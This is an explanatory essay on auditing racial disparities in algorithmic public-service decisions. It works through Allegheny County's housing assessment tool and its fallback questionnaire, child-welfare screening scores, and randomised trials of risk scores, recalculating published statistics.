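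The method works well for frisks because they have one clear purpose and officers record whether they found a weapon. Housing programmes have several purposes, and any record of need may be a poor proxy outcome. Jung and colleagues allow auditors to adjust for legitimate factors other than risk, but warn that this can reintroduce included-variable bias.

### How health researchers define disparity

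Health researchers had faced the same choice earlier. In 2003 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published *Unequal Treatment*, a report to Congress on racial differences in care. Its committee counted differences as disparities when they came from the way health systems operate, the "legal and regulatory climate" or discrimination by doctors. It excluded differences due to clinical need, the appropriateness of a treatment or patients' preferences.

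The committee accepted preferences only if patients had a full and accurate understanding of their options. In a few studies, minority patients refused recommended treatment more often than white patients, but the differences were generally small and did not fully explain the gaps in care. A housing auditor can apply the same condition. If B's members turn down more apartments, the auditor should check whether staff offered them worse ones.

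The committee also excluded "access-related factors", such as insurance and income, because Congress had asked about differences that access could not explain. Later researchers dropped that exclusion. McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) define a disparity as a difference in treatment or access that health and preferences do not justify, so a gap that arises because one group is poorer counts in full. This broader definition is more useful for auditing public services, where unequal access is often the main complaint.

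Cook, McGuire and Miranda (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Mental Health Care Disparities, 2000–2004*, estimated from American survey data how much care Black and Hispanic people would have used if they had been as healthy as white people but had kept their own incomes, education and insurance. They combined each person's health measures into one index and ranked people within their own group by this index. To predict each Black or Hispanic person's use of care, they then replaced that person's index value with that of the white person at the same rank.

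In 2003–2004, 18.1% of white people and 9.2% of Black people had some spending on mental health care, a raw gap of 8.9 points. After adjusting for differences in health, the gap was 6.2 points. Both gaps had grown since 2000–2001, the raw gap by 0.9 points and the adjusted gap by 1.1, but only the adjusted increase was statistically significant. The two increases are close in size, so the adjustment mostly helped by reducing the margin of error.

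Choi's newer method uses weights. It applies them to 920 Black and 4,460 white intensive care patients and asks who received a right heart catheter, a tube that doctors thread into the heart to take measurements. For a Black patient,

weight = chance of being Black given income and education ÷ chance of being Black given income, education and health

Suppose 20% of patients with a certain income and education are Black, but only 10% of those who also have very low blood pressure are. Each Black patient in this low-blood-pressure group then counts twice. White patients get weights in the same way. The weighted groups have similar health at each level of income and education, but each keeps its own mix of incomes. The table shows how much more or less likely Black patients were than White patients to get the catheter, in percentage points.

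| What Choi holds equal | Weighted to all patients' characteristics | Weighted to Black patients' characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Health, income and education | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Health only | −2.4 | −0.4 |

None of these figures is statistically significant, so they are not evidence of how hospitals treated anyone. But they show that the result can change direction depending on what the researcher holds equal, and that the choice of reference population also affects it. An auditor should make both choices before seeing any results.

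The choice of variables seems to matter more than the choice of technique. Lê Cook, McGuire and Lock (2010), in *Comparing Methods of Racial and Ethnic Disparities Measurement across Different Settings*, found that methods following the Institute of Medicine's definition gave similar disparities, all larger than the disparity that remained after adjusting for all the variables. Cook, McGuire and Meara (2009) found that using less health information significantly reduced the estimated disparities, so a housing audit with a crude measure of need may understate the gap.

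### Whether an agency can point to the law

Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, an eligibility rule can create a disparity even if staff apply it perfectly. The argument for judging services this way is that help exists to relieve need, so people in equal need should have an equal chance of getting it. If auditors always accepted the eligibility rule as given, they would find a service fair even if the legislature had written a rule that only group A could meet.

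Others hold that an agency applying binding law should be judged by how it acts within that law. Staff can't lawfully give a home reserved for veterans to someone who never served, and elected officials may have reasons other than need for reserving it, such as a debt to people who fought. Need isn't a neutral standard either, since someone has to decide whether a sick man's risk of dying outweighs the harm to a child growing up in a car. Jackson and colleagues' framework can accommodate this view, because it lets a researcher limit a study to the people a particular institution is responsible for and treats the criteria for entering the study as allowable.

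However, limiting an audit to eligible people can distort it. Suppose that in group B only people with a caseworker get a certificate. B's certified members will then be easier to reach by phone than A's, so we would expect them to be housed more often. If both groups have a service rate of 50%, a later step in the process may be putting B at a disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues warn that selection can mask a disparity in this way when the candidates left in the disadvantaged group are better placed.

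The legal defence is strong when another body wrote the rule and the agency has no discretion. In that case, the auditor should direct the finding to whoever can change the law. But agencies write many of their own rules. In Los Angeles, for example, the local system's own guidance required most candidates for supportive housing to have identity documents on file. Even under a strict statute, an agency can often help people collect the proof they need.

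In the opening example, the county could send someone to find shelter records and arrange doctors' letters for the 150 people in B who meet the definition but can't prove it, but it would still have only 460 homes. If it treated certified people in the two groups alike, as it does now, each group's service rate would be 23%, and people in A would get 30 fewer homes.

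## A worked audit: the Allegheny Housing Assessment

In August 2020, Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT questionnaire with a tool that predicts risk from county records. Black and white clients had similar scores under the new tool, but white clients still got housing help more often. Cheng and colleagues published figures detailed enough for an outsider to check where the gap arose and whether the new tool changed it.

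### The tool and its fallback

The Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) ranks homeless people for longer-term housing programmes. It came out of a partnership that the county and a New Zealand research group began in 2014, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020).

In the version that Cheng and colleagues studied, three models each predict one outcome for a person over the next 12 months: a jail booking, an inpatient mental health stay, or at least four emergency room visits. The two health outcomes count only if Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for the care. Each model produces a score from 1 to 20. Software converts the three scores into points, adds them up and sorts the totals into tenths, so the final score runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk.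 The models use age, gender and records from courts, jails, clinics, child welfare and homelessness services, but not race.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models treat missing health data as zero. A man with a long psychiatric history who arrived from Ohio last month would have few records, so he would look healthy.

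The county's fallback assessment for such cases, Alt-AHA, consists of questions from the old VI-SPDAT. The developers chose the questions that best predicted the same three outcomes and dropped 39 that intake staff did not want to ask, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Adults without children answer 27 questions, such as how long ago they last had stable housing and how often they have been to an emergency room in the past six months.

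Staff must use the fallback if the person has had an ID in the county's database for less than 90 days, moved to the county within the last 90 days, has not lived there consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence. They sometimes use it in other cases, and must then record why.

The software calculates an AHA score for everyone. The higher of the two scores counts, so if Ruth's thin records give her a 3 and her answers give her a 6, she joins the queue with a 6. This protects people whose records give them too low a score, but it also means that a second assessment can raise a client's score and never lower it. If two scores were unrelated and every value from 1 to 10 were equally likely, taking the higher one would raise the average from 5.5 to 7.15. Cheng and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) among clients who had both scores.

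The eligibility check, waiting list and referral come next. When people on the list have the same score, chronically homeless people and veterans get priority, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020). These tiebreakers probably matter a great deal, because the county assessed about 1,450 eligible single-adult households in 2019, an average of 145 for each of ten scores.

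### What auditors could see before launch

The consultancy Eticas checked the models for the county before launch. Castillo and colleagues tested them on the records of 5,550 people who had called the county's housing line between January 2016 and March 2017. Among the 3,829 single adults with complete data, 22.9% of white people and 23.0% of Black people scored 9 or 10.

The auditors also calculated how often the tool missed people who later came to harm, counting a score below 9 as a miss. It missed 49% of white people and 43% of Black people who went on to have an inpatient mental health stay. For frequent emergency visits, it missed 51% of white people and 46% of Black people. It also missed 62% of Black people who were later booked into jail. The corresponding rate for white people is 59% in the audit's table but 52% in its text, so the racial gap is either 3 or 10 percentage points.

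Castillo and colleagues concluded that none of the racial differences was a serious concern. Their standard was lenient, because they considered a difference a problem only if one group's rate was more than 50% higher than the other's. A tool that missed 59% of one group's cases and 40% of the other's would have passed.

The auditors finished in March 2020, five months before launch. They knew staff could use a second questionnaire, but tested only the main score. They said the county's allocation of housing needed a separate assessment, and advised the county to record both the score and the final decision for each client. In November 2020 the county retrained the models on newer data, so the version they had checked was in use for only about three months.

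### Following the decisions

Cheng and colleagues used 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the launch. They counted an assessment as served if it led to enrolment in permanent supportive housing, transitional housing or rapid rehousing, which combines temporary rent support with help finding a home.

They left out families and young people, who made up 36.1% of assessments, because extra rules govern their priority. This is a serious omission for a study of race, because in the data Castillo and colleagues audited, 65% of families with children were Black, compared with 53% of single adults.

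Cheng and colleagues ran the new tool on the records of people assessed before its launch, so they could compare how the old and new tools scored the same clients. Without that comparison, a change in scores might only mean that different people were asking for help.

| | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 2,176 | 2,147 | 1,141 | 1,078 |
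| Average VI-SPDAT score | 7.5 | 8.4 | – | – |
| Average AHA score | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Had a fallback assessment | – | – | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Fallback score counted | – | – | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| Chronically homeless | 25.2% | 29.8% | 35.4% | 38.6% |
| Veterans | 9.1% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Enrolled | 14.5% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 23.3% |

Before the launch, white clients scored higher on the VI-SPDAT, and Black and white clients with the same score enrolled at the same rate. In a Kitagawa decomposition, nearly all of the racial gap in enrolment would therefore fall in the part due to differences in scores.

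The same decisions look less fair when clients are compared by AHA score. Among people whom AHA would have given a 9 or 10, white clients enrolled more often than Black clients. Staff had not seen those scores and were following the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. If the questionnaire underrated Black clients' need, serving clients equally at each VI-SPDAT score meant serving Black clients less often than white clients with the same need. AHA is also an imperfect measure of need, since one of its three outcomes is a jail booking. Because the result depends on the score used, an auditor who reports service rates at equal scores should always name the score.

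After the launch, Black clients had slightly higher AHA scores on average, yet white clients still enrolled more often. However, the averages include the low AHA scores of people with little data on record, even where staff used a higher fallback score instead. An auditor should compare the scores staff used to rank people.

### What the regressions add

Differences in age, disability or other characteristics might account for these patterns, so Cheng and colleagues used logistic regression. This method estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of enrolment, which are the chance of enrolling divided by the chance of not enrolling. In outline, their first model is

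log-odds of enrolment = score + period + (score × period) + race + other characteristics

The interaction between score and period shows that scores mattered more after the launch. With all the controls included, an extra AHA point made almost no difference to the odds of getting housing before the launch, but multiplied them by about 1.35 afterwards. The new scores therefore influenced who got housing, so staff ignoring the tool cannot explain the remaining gap.

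Over the whole period, Black clients' odds were about 0.85 times those of white clients with similar scores and characteristics. Cheng and colleagues describe this difference as statistically significant in every version of the model, although their table doesn't mark it as significant in the version that controls for demographics and eligibility but not the date.

A second model tests whether the racial gap changed differently for clients with low, medium and high scores. Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences and concluded that they had no evidence that the gap narrowed in any band. They did not use the coefficients to compare Black and white clients in each band, but the coefficients imply the following.

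| AHA score | Black clients' odds relative to white clients', before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| 5–8 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 9–10 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

On these estimates, the gap closed among the highest scorers, who have the best chance of a place, and a new one opened among the lowest. The uncertainty is large, and the estimate for the low band may well depend on a handful of enrolments. When the model treats the score as a number instead of three bands, the same pattern has a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This evidence is too weak to establish an improvement among the highest scorers, but it is a good reason to repeat the analysis with more data.

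Both models leave out the 399 assessments in which staff used the fallback, so neither can detect a disparity that arises through it. All 399 took place after the launch, so leaving them out removes most people with sparse records from the later group but not from the earlier one. The two groups are therefore not quite comparable.

### Unequal service through the fallback

In the fallback group, 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients enrolled. The paper is unclear about whether this group includes everyone who took the fallback assessment or only those whose fallback score counted.

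The enrolment rates of 15.4% for Black clients and 30.0% for white clients are shares of the assessments in which the fallback score counted. That score counted for 8.0% of 1,141 Black clients and 20.7% of 1,078 white clients, or about 91 and 223 assessments. Fourteen enrolments out of 91 make 15.4%, and 67 out of 223 make 30.0%. These counts also reproduce the paper's test statistic of −2.72. No whole number of enrolments gives either percentage if the denominators are the roughly 135 Black and 264 white clients who took the assessment. The paper gives the number of fallback scores used as 370 in its text, but its table implies about 314.

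White clients took the fallback twice as often as Black clients, mainly because the county knew less about them. They averaged 0.82 on the data quality indicator, where 1 is best, compared with 0.91 for Black clients. Workers often recorded that white clients had not lived in the county consistently or had used few services. The county had planned for only a small group to need the fallback. Its Department of Human Services still estimates that about 5% of cases will lack enough data for an AHA score, but staff used the fallback in 18% of the assessments in the study.

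Cheng and colleagues attribute the persistent gap partly to data quality and partly to eligibility. Their regression on the 399 fallback assessments gives this explanation limited support.

| What the model holds equal | Black clients' odds relative to white clients' |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| The score that counted | 0.54 |
| Also data quality and which score counted | 0.50 |
| Also demographics and eligibility | 0.57 |
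| Also the date | 0.52 |

The last two estimates are not statistically significant. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, this is mostly because the margin of error grew, not because the disparity clearly shrank. Clients with better records were more likely to enrol, and Black clients generally had better records, so data quality can't explain why fewer of them enrolled. Data quality does explain why more white clients reached the fallback.

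Chronic homelessness could explain at most roughly half of the enrolment gap between Black and White clients across all the assessments after the launch. About 21% of those assessments led to enrolment. If, as an extreme case, only chronically homeless people enrolled, and at the same rate in both groups, that rate would be 58%. White clients were 3.2 percentage points more likely to be chronically homeless, which would produce a gap of less than 2 points. The difference in veteran status would push the gap in the opposite direction, because more Black clients were veterans.

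### Recalculating the gap

The calculations in this part use the published figures but do not appear in the paper. The gap between Black and white clients' enrolment rates rose from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points, while the ratio of Black to white clients' rates rose from 0.82 to 0.84. The disparity therefore widened slightly by the first measure and narrowed slightly by the second. For Black clients to match white clients' rate after the launch, 43 more of their assessments would have had to end in enrolment.

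Kitagawa's method can split the later gap by which score was used, with the two routes replacing the score bands. Subtracting the fallback cases from the totals gives main-route enrolment rates of about 19.9% for Black clients and 21.6% for white clients.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal service in the fallback route | 14.35% × 14.6 | 2.1 |
| Unequal service in the main route | 85.65% × 1.7 | 1.5 |
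| White clients' greater use of the fallback | 12.7% × 2.0 | 0.3 |

The parts add up to 3.8 before rounding. More than half of the gap comes from a route that handled only 14% of assessments. White clients' greater use of that route contributes very little by itself, because overall enrolment rates in the two routes were similar.

Making the fallback fair would close less than a third of the gap, though, not half. If Black clients in that route had enrolled at the same rate as white clients, about 13 more of them would have got a place, and closing the gap would have taken 43. The split gives the fallback more weight because it averages the two groups' use of that route, and few Black clients used it. The split also does not account for the limited number of places.

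In the fallback route, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from about 5 to 24 points, but it excludes zero. In the main route, the gap has a standard error of 1.9 points, so its 95% interval runs from −2.0 to 5.4. Cheng and colleagues correctly report no significant disparity there, but the data are also consistent with a disparity larger than the overall gap.

Whether the new tool changed anything is even less certain. The overall gap grew by 0.7 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the interval for the change runs from −3.4 to 4.8. That range includes −3.1, the change that would have closed the gap completely. If the true gap had fallen from 3.1 points to zero, a study of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change. An 80% chance would have required roughly 23,000 assessments.

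The gap after the launch is easier to establish than the change in the gap, because its interval, 0.4 to 7.2 points, excludes zero. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that white clients still enrolled more often under the new tool, though it is very poor evidence that the tool failed to reduce the disparity.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they ignore repeat assessments. In the years before AHA, people were routinely assessed several times within days or weeks, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), an updated account of the tool's methods. Cheng and colleagues allow for this in the standard errors of their main regressions but not in the simple rates. Repeats also lower the enrolment rate per assessment, so part of the rise in both groups' rates could be because staff repeated fewer assessments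 after the launch.

### The pandemic, the authors and the outcome

Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order for the county began on 23 March 2020, the tool went live on 28 August, and the order ended on 24 September. The county had changed its programmes at short notice to reduce the number of people without housing, and enrolment was already rising in both groups before the launch. The tool therefore can't account for the whole increase. Cheng and colleagues also found that the racial gap fell briefly after the launch and then grew again, though none of these changes was statistically significant.

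The controls for year and season remove changes that affected everyone equally, but not changes that helped one group more, such as a new programme for people in a particular shelter. Chronically homeless people also made up a much larger share of both groups after the launch, perhaps because the pandemic altered who sought help or because staff recorded chronic homelessness more often.

The authors had ties to the tool or the county. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of AHA, Alexandra Chouldechova gave feedback on its methods, and Cameron Drayton had been an intern for the county. They disclose all this, and the county could comment on the paper but not block it. Their main finding is more credible because it is unflattering to the tool. The same research group also helped build the fallback, so they were not shifting the blame to someone else's product. Even so, decisions such as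 leaving the fallback out of the main regressions deserve review by someone with no stake in the result.

Enrolment is also a limited outcome. A person who enrols may never move in, and permanent supportive housing, which can last indefinitely, counts the same as temporary help with rent. If white clients more often got permanent homes and Black clients more often got temporary help, equal enrolment rates would hide a large inequality. The study also follows some people for less time than others, so some people assessed in early 2022 may have enrolled after the data ended.

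The rates also depend on the denominator. In the study, 16% of assessments before the launch led to enrolment. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) says that just under one in three assessed households enrolled in the previous year. That figure includes families and counts households instead of assessments, so the two don't necessarily conflict. But someone who heard only the first figure would think the chance of housing much lower than someone who heard only the second.

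### The 2025 update

In August 2025 the county began using a new version of AHA. It adds a fourth outcome, any shelter stay or contact with street outreach within a year. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives this outcome half the weight in the score and the other three a sixth each. The change makes sense for a housing programme. The new version has an AUC of 0.68 for predicting future homelessness, compared with only 0.54 for the old one.

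The fallback questionnaire has not kept up with changes to the main score. Its AUC for future homelessness is 0.55, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. People with thin records may therefore be ranked by a questionnaire that barely predicts the outcome with the most weight in everyone else's score. The department calls the two scores comparable, which was reasonable when both aimed at the same three outcomes, but the developers would need to check this again now.

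The new version also moves priority from women to men. Women's share of single adults scoring 10 fell from 30% to 23%, because men more often have a recorded shelter stay or outreach contact in the following year (38% against 26%). That record is a proxy outcome, and it misses people who spend the year on friends' sofas. The shift deserves more attention than it got, because Castillo and colleagues had already found that the original tool missed 54% of the women who later had a mental health stay, compared with 41% of the men. The department concluded that the update does not substantially change who gets housing.

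It is also unclear whether the new models use race. The FAQ says they don't, but the methods document lists race and ethnicity among 30 candidate demographic variables and says the homelessness model uses 29 of them. If that list is accurate, the homelessness model must use at least one variable for race or ethnicity. An auditor should ask for the full list of variables before testing anything.

*Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), a web page that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services has since updated, says that AHA has been "shown to improve equity in the allocation of housing resources". It cites the Eticas review, which tested scores, not allocation. The page's list of publications includes neither the study by Cheng and colleagues nor the independent impact evaluation that the department had planned to commission in 2021.

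For the update, the department again compared scores. Black people make up 53% of single adults who score 10 under the new version and 52% under the old one, but these figures do not show how many of them enrol. The department already has much of the data it needs to find out. To build the new models, it assembled 27,709 assessments of 17,676 people, with each person's score, any fallback score, chronic homelessness status, caseworker and whether the assessment led to housing. The methods document states that 13.3% of assessments led to housing, but does not break this figure down by race.

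## Separating the effect of the tool from the judgement of staff

The Allegheny housing figures show who enrolled after the county launched its new tool, but not what staff would have done without the scores. Housing staff there also have little discretion, while staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect have much more. Researchers have used several methods to work out how much of a racial gap in screening decisions comes from the score and how much from the staff who read it.

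### Three ways of deciding

Suppose a teacher reports that a boy keeps coming to school hungry. Hotline staff can screen the report in, which means sending an investigator to the family, or screen it out. They might decide with or without seeing a risk score. The agency could also take the decision away from them and investigate every family that scores above a cutoff.

In August 2016, Allegheny County began giving its hotline staff a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for all three ways of deciding.

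| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone (before the launch) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

An auditor can make two subtractions with these gaps:

effect of giving staff the tool = gap for staff with the tool − gap for staff alone = 7.1 − 7.8 = −0.7 points

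effect of keeping staff in charge = gap for staff with the tool − gap for the tool alone = 7.1 − 17.9 = −10.8 points

The claims that staff reduce the tool's disparity and that the tool reduces the staff's disparity can therefore both be right. An agency needs to know what staff would do without the tool when deciding whether to keep it, and what the tool would do without staff when deciding whether to let them override the score.

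### What each method can identify

| Method | What it compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Staff with the tool and the tool alone | The agency would have used the rule that the researcher chose |
| Before and after | Staff with the tool and staff alone | Nothing else changed the gap at the same time |
| Difference-in-differences | The change in the gap where staff got the tool and the change where they didn't | Both gaps would have changed equally without the tool |
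| Randomised trial | Staff with the tool and staff alone, in the same months | Chance decided which cases had a score, and seeing some scores didn't affect how staff handled the other cases |

A simulation that applies a cutoff to the scores of past cases shows exactly which children the rule would have picked for investigation, but not what would have happened to them, because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal or prevent harm.

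Difference-in-differences uses a second set of cases to estimate what would have happened without the tool. If the racial gap falls by 5 points where staff got the tool and by 2 points where they didn't, the tool's estimated effect is a 3-point reduction. This requires data on both sets of cases from before and after the tool was introduced, and the earlier data are often missing. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where software could display the score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 and reported that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, though the effect faded over time.

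After the launch, however, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 for both. Morning teams may already have been stricter before the launch, but Haim and Vaithianathan couldn't check because they had no record of which earlier cases teams had discussed in the morning. They adjusted for the date and the supervisor, which helps but doesn't replace a comparison with the period before the launch.

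A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, but it estimates only what happens when staff get the score, not what the tool would do by itself. Agencies can rarely test the tool alone, because the law may require an investigation however low the score is.

### The Allegheny simulation and its correction

The version of the AFST in these figures combined two predictions. One was the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. The other was the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened the report in. Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20, which was the highest for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the software marked the report as a mandatory screen-in, though a supervisor could override this. The researchers left out reports of abuse that state law requires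 the county to investigate, because no score could affect those.

Stapleton and colleagues' figures correct an earlier paper by the same team, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). In April 2022 the county told the researchers that its analysts used a different dataset and exclusions. The old identifiers for children contained errors, and a new field marked families that already had an open case. The county also advised the researchers to drop some reports, including those from truancy courts.

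| | First analysis (Black, white) | Corrected analysis (Black, white) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 52.5%, 41.2% | 50.5%, 42.7% |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8%, 52.8% | 50.2%, 43.1% |
| Tool alone | 71.0%, 51.0% | 67.9%, 50.0% |
| Records after the launch | 51,750 | 35,697 |

In the first analysis, the share of children staff investigated seemed to rise by about 10 percentage points after the launch. That increase disappeared with the new data. The apparent reduction in the racial gap from giving staff the tool also shrank, from 2.3 points to 0.7. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, had already found that the county screened in about 45% of cases both before and after the launch, which fits the corrected figures much better.

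The effect of keeping staff in charge hardly changed, from 11 points to 10.8. It is measured by comparing two ways of deciding about the same children, so errors in the file partly cancel out. A before-and-after comparison uses two different sets of children, and the old exclusions had distorted the later set more than the earlier one.

The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the second. The researchers counted a decision to screen in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about whether the tool or staff are more accurate.

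### Equal numbers of investigations

Under the simulated rule, the county investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues chose 15 partly because it gave a total number of investigations close to the real one. The totals were close in their first dataset, where the rule screened in about 62% of Black and white children for investigation and staff screened in 58%. In the corrected data the figures are about 59% and 47%, so following the rule would require over a quarter more investigations. Some of the 17.9-point gap might therefore come from investigating more families.

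The published counts allow a rough check. If the county had investigated every child marked as mandatory and a random 61% of the other children scoring 15 or more, it would have investigated as many children as staff did. This rule would have screened in about 54.2% of Black children and 38.7% of white children, a gap of 15.5 points. That is still more than twice the staff's gap, so the number of investigations explains only a small part of the difference. The researchers also found that staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cutoff from 10 to 20 in their first dataset.

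The smaller gap doesn't prove that staff noticed a racial bias in the score and corrected it. Suppose staff ignored race completely and screened in 62.9% of children who scored 15 or more and 23.3% of those who scored lower. The results would be

Black children: 0.679 × 62.9% + 0.321 × 23.3% = 50.2%

white children: 0.500 × 62.9% + 0.500 × 23.3% = 43.1%

These are the rates that Stapleton and colleagues report. Staff who follow a score only loosely pass on only part of its disparity. Staff who decided by coin toss would remove the gap entirely, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that staff used good judgement.

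The argument that staff used good judgement relies on other evidence. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 hotline workers and supervisors, who said they weighed the whole report and allowed for things the tool couldn't take into account. Their account is plausible, but the interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the last decisions in the data, and by then staff were using a later version of the tool.

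### Before and after the tool in Allegheny

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied what the same tool changed compared with staff working alone. They used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, nearly all the pre-pandemic years for which the county could supply comparable data. They counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black children.

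Before the tool's launch, staff screened in Black reports at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than white reports. The gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards (95% interval 1.9 to 4.8). Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, it fell by 3.1 points from an initial 6.4.

Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores, 18 to 20, where the gap fell from 9.2 points to 3.2. The software marks most of these reports for investigation unless a supervisor objects, so this default probably mattered more than the score itself. A tool that only displayed a score might have narrowed the gap much less.

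Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced disparities, comparing staff who used it with staff working alone. The simulation compares staff who used the tool with the tool alone, so both results can be true. They object that the simulation is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair reason not to use the simulation to judge the county's actual policy, but it is still useful to an agency considering a stricter default or fewer staff.

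The 3.3-point fall is also larger than the 0.7-point fall in Stapleton and colleagues' before-and-after figures. Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports rather than children, so a family with five children isn't counted five times. They also follow decisions for longer, and their baseline starts in 2010 rather than January 2015. In their data, the gap was unusually small in the last quarter before the launch, and a short baseline gives that quarter more weight.

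The overall effect is less certain because the gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again, though the reduction among the highest scorers lasted. The method also assumes that nothing else affected Black and white families differently at the time. The opioid crisis, for example, mainly affected white communities in those years, so the researchers adjusted for allegations involving drugs or alcohol.

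For foster care, the researchers could use difference-in-differences. The law already requires staff to investigate reports of abuse, so a score doesn't help them decide whether to investigate, and these reports can serve as the comparison. The table shows how much more often Black children were in foster care within three months of a report than white children were, before the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

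| Type of report | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly neglect, where staff use the score | 3.9 points | 2.0 points | −1.9 |
| Abuse, where the law requires an investigation | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | −0.2 |

The difference between the two changes is 1.6 points before rounding. With adjustments it is 1.7 points, about half the original gap, but the 95% interval just includes zero. The same method can't measure the effect on screening, because the county investigated every abuse report in both periods.

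A smaller gap can come from investigating fewer Black families or more white ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured how often staff screened out a report and the child then entered foster care within six months. This fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports about white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports about Black families. The larger relative fall for white families suggests that the tool mainly led staff to investigate high-risk white families they used to miss. That may well have protected some children, but it won't satisfy critics who wanted the county to investigate fewer Black families.

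Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that they built the AFST under contract to the county, still work with it, and have interests in a data consultancy. These ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the analysis, especially because other researchers can apply for the data.

### Showing the score at random

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted entry into foster care, while the same software showed no score for the rest. A family kept its status if someone reported it again, so the trial compared 4,681 children whose cases either always had a score available or never did.

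Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, though this result alone falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that can signal maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six components in advance but not the method of combining them. They got similar results with several other methods, which makes it less likely that the improvement reflects a lucky choice.

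With the tool, teams changed which families they chose to investigate. Children they screened out later had fewer worrying hospital visits than those screened out without it, and investigators found injuries more often among the children teams screened in. But teams didn't investigate more families overall, or high scorers more often than before, so an auditor who judged the tool's influence by how closely staff followed the score would have concluded that it had none.

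The meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams wrote more often about siblings, custody and what was new in a family's situation when they had a score. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and left workers more time to consider the current report.

The trial also offers some evidence about race. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the tool screened in Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. Across all scores, the tool cut the share of Black children screened in by 13 percentage points, but that estimate is imprecise.

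The trial included only about 170 Black children, and one of the groups behind the low-risk result may have had as few as 23. Reports named 2.24 children on average and siblings get the same decision, so 23 children represent roughly 10 separate decisions. If the true rate were 50%, the estimate for such a group could easily be 30 percentage points too high or too low. A 60-point difference is hard to attribute to chance alone, but there is little reason to expect an effect that large in another county.

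Grimon and Mills also simulated using the tool alone, holding the share of children investigated at 30%. It would have screened in more Hispanic and low-income children than staff alone did. Staff with the tool had the smallest estimated gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income, although some of those estimates are imprecise. This similar pattern, from a different county and with equal numbers of investigations, supports the Allegheny simulation.

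Workers in the trial saw scores for some families and not for others, so they may have learned habits from the tool that they then applied to everyone. That would make the measured effect too small. Grimon and Mills found no sign that habits carried over in this way, but their estimates for each part of the trial were too uncertain to rule this out.

A second trial tested a score at a later stage. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that supervisors in Northampton County received a score for a random share of 4,752 children over 14 months of investigations. Access to the score increased services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that access widened racial disparities, though a trial of this size could miss a modest change in an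 outcome as rare as foster care.
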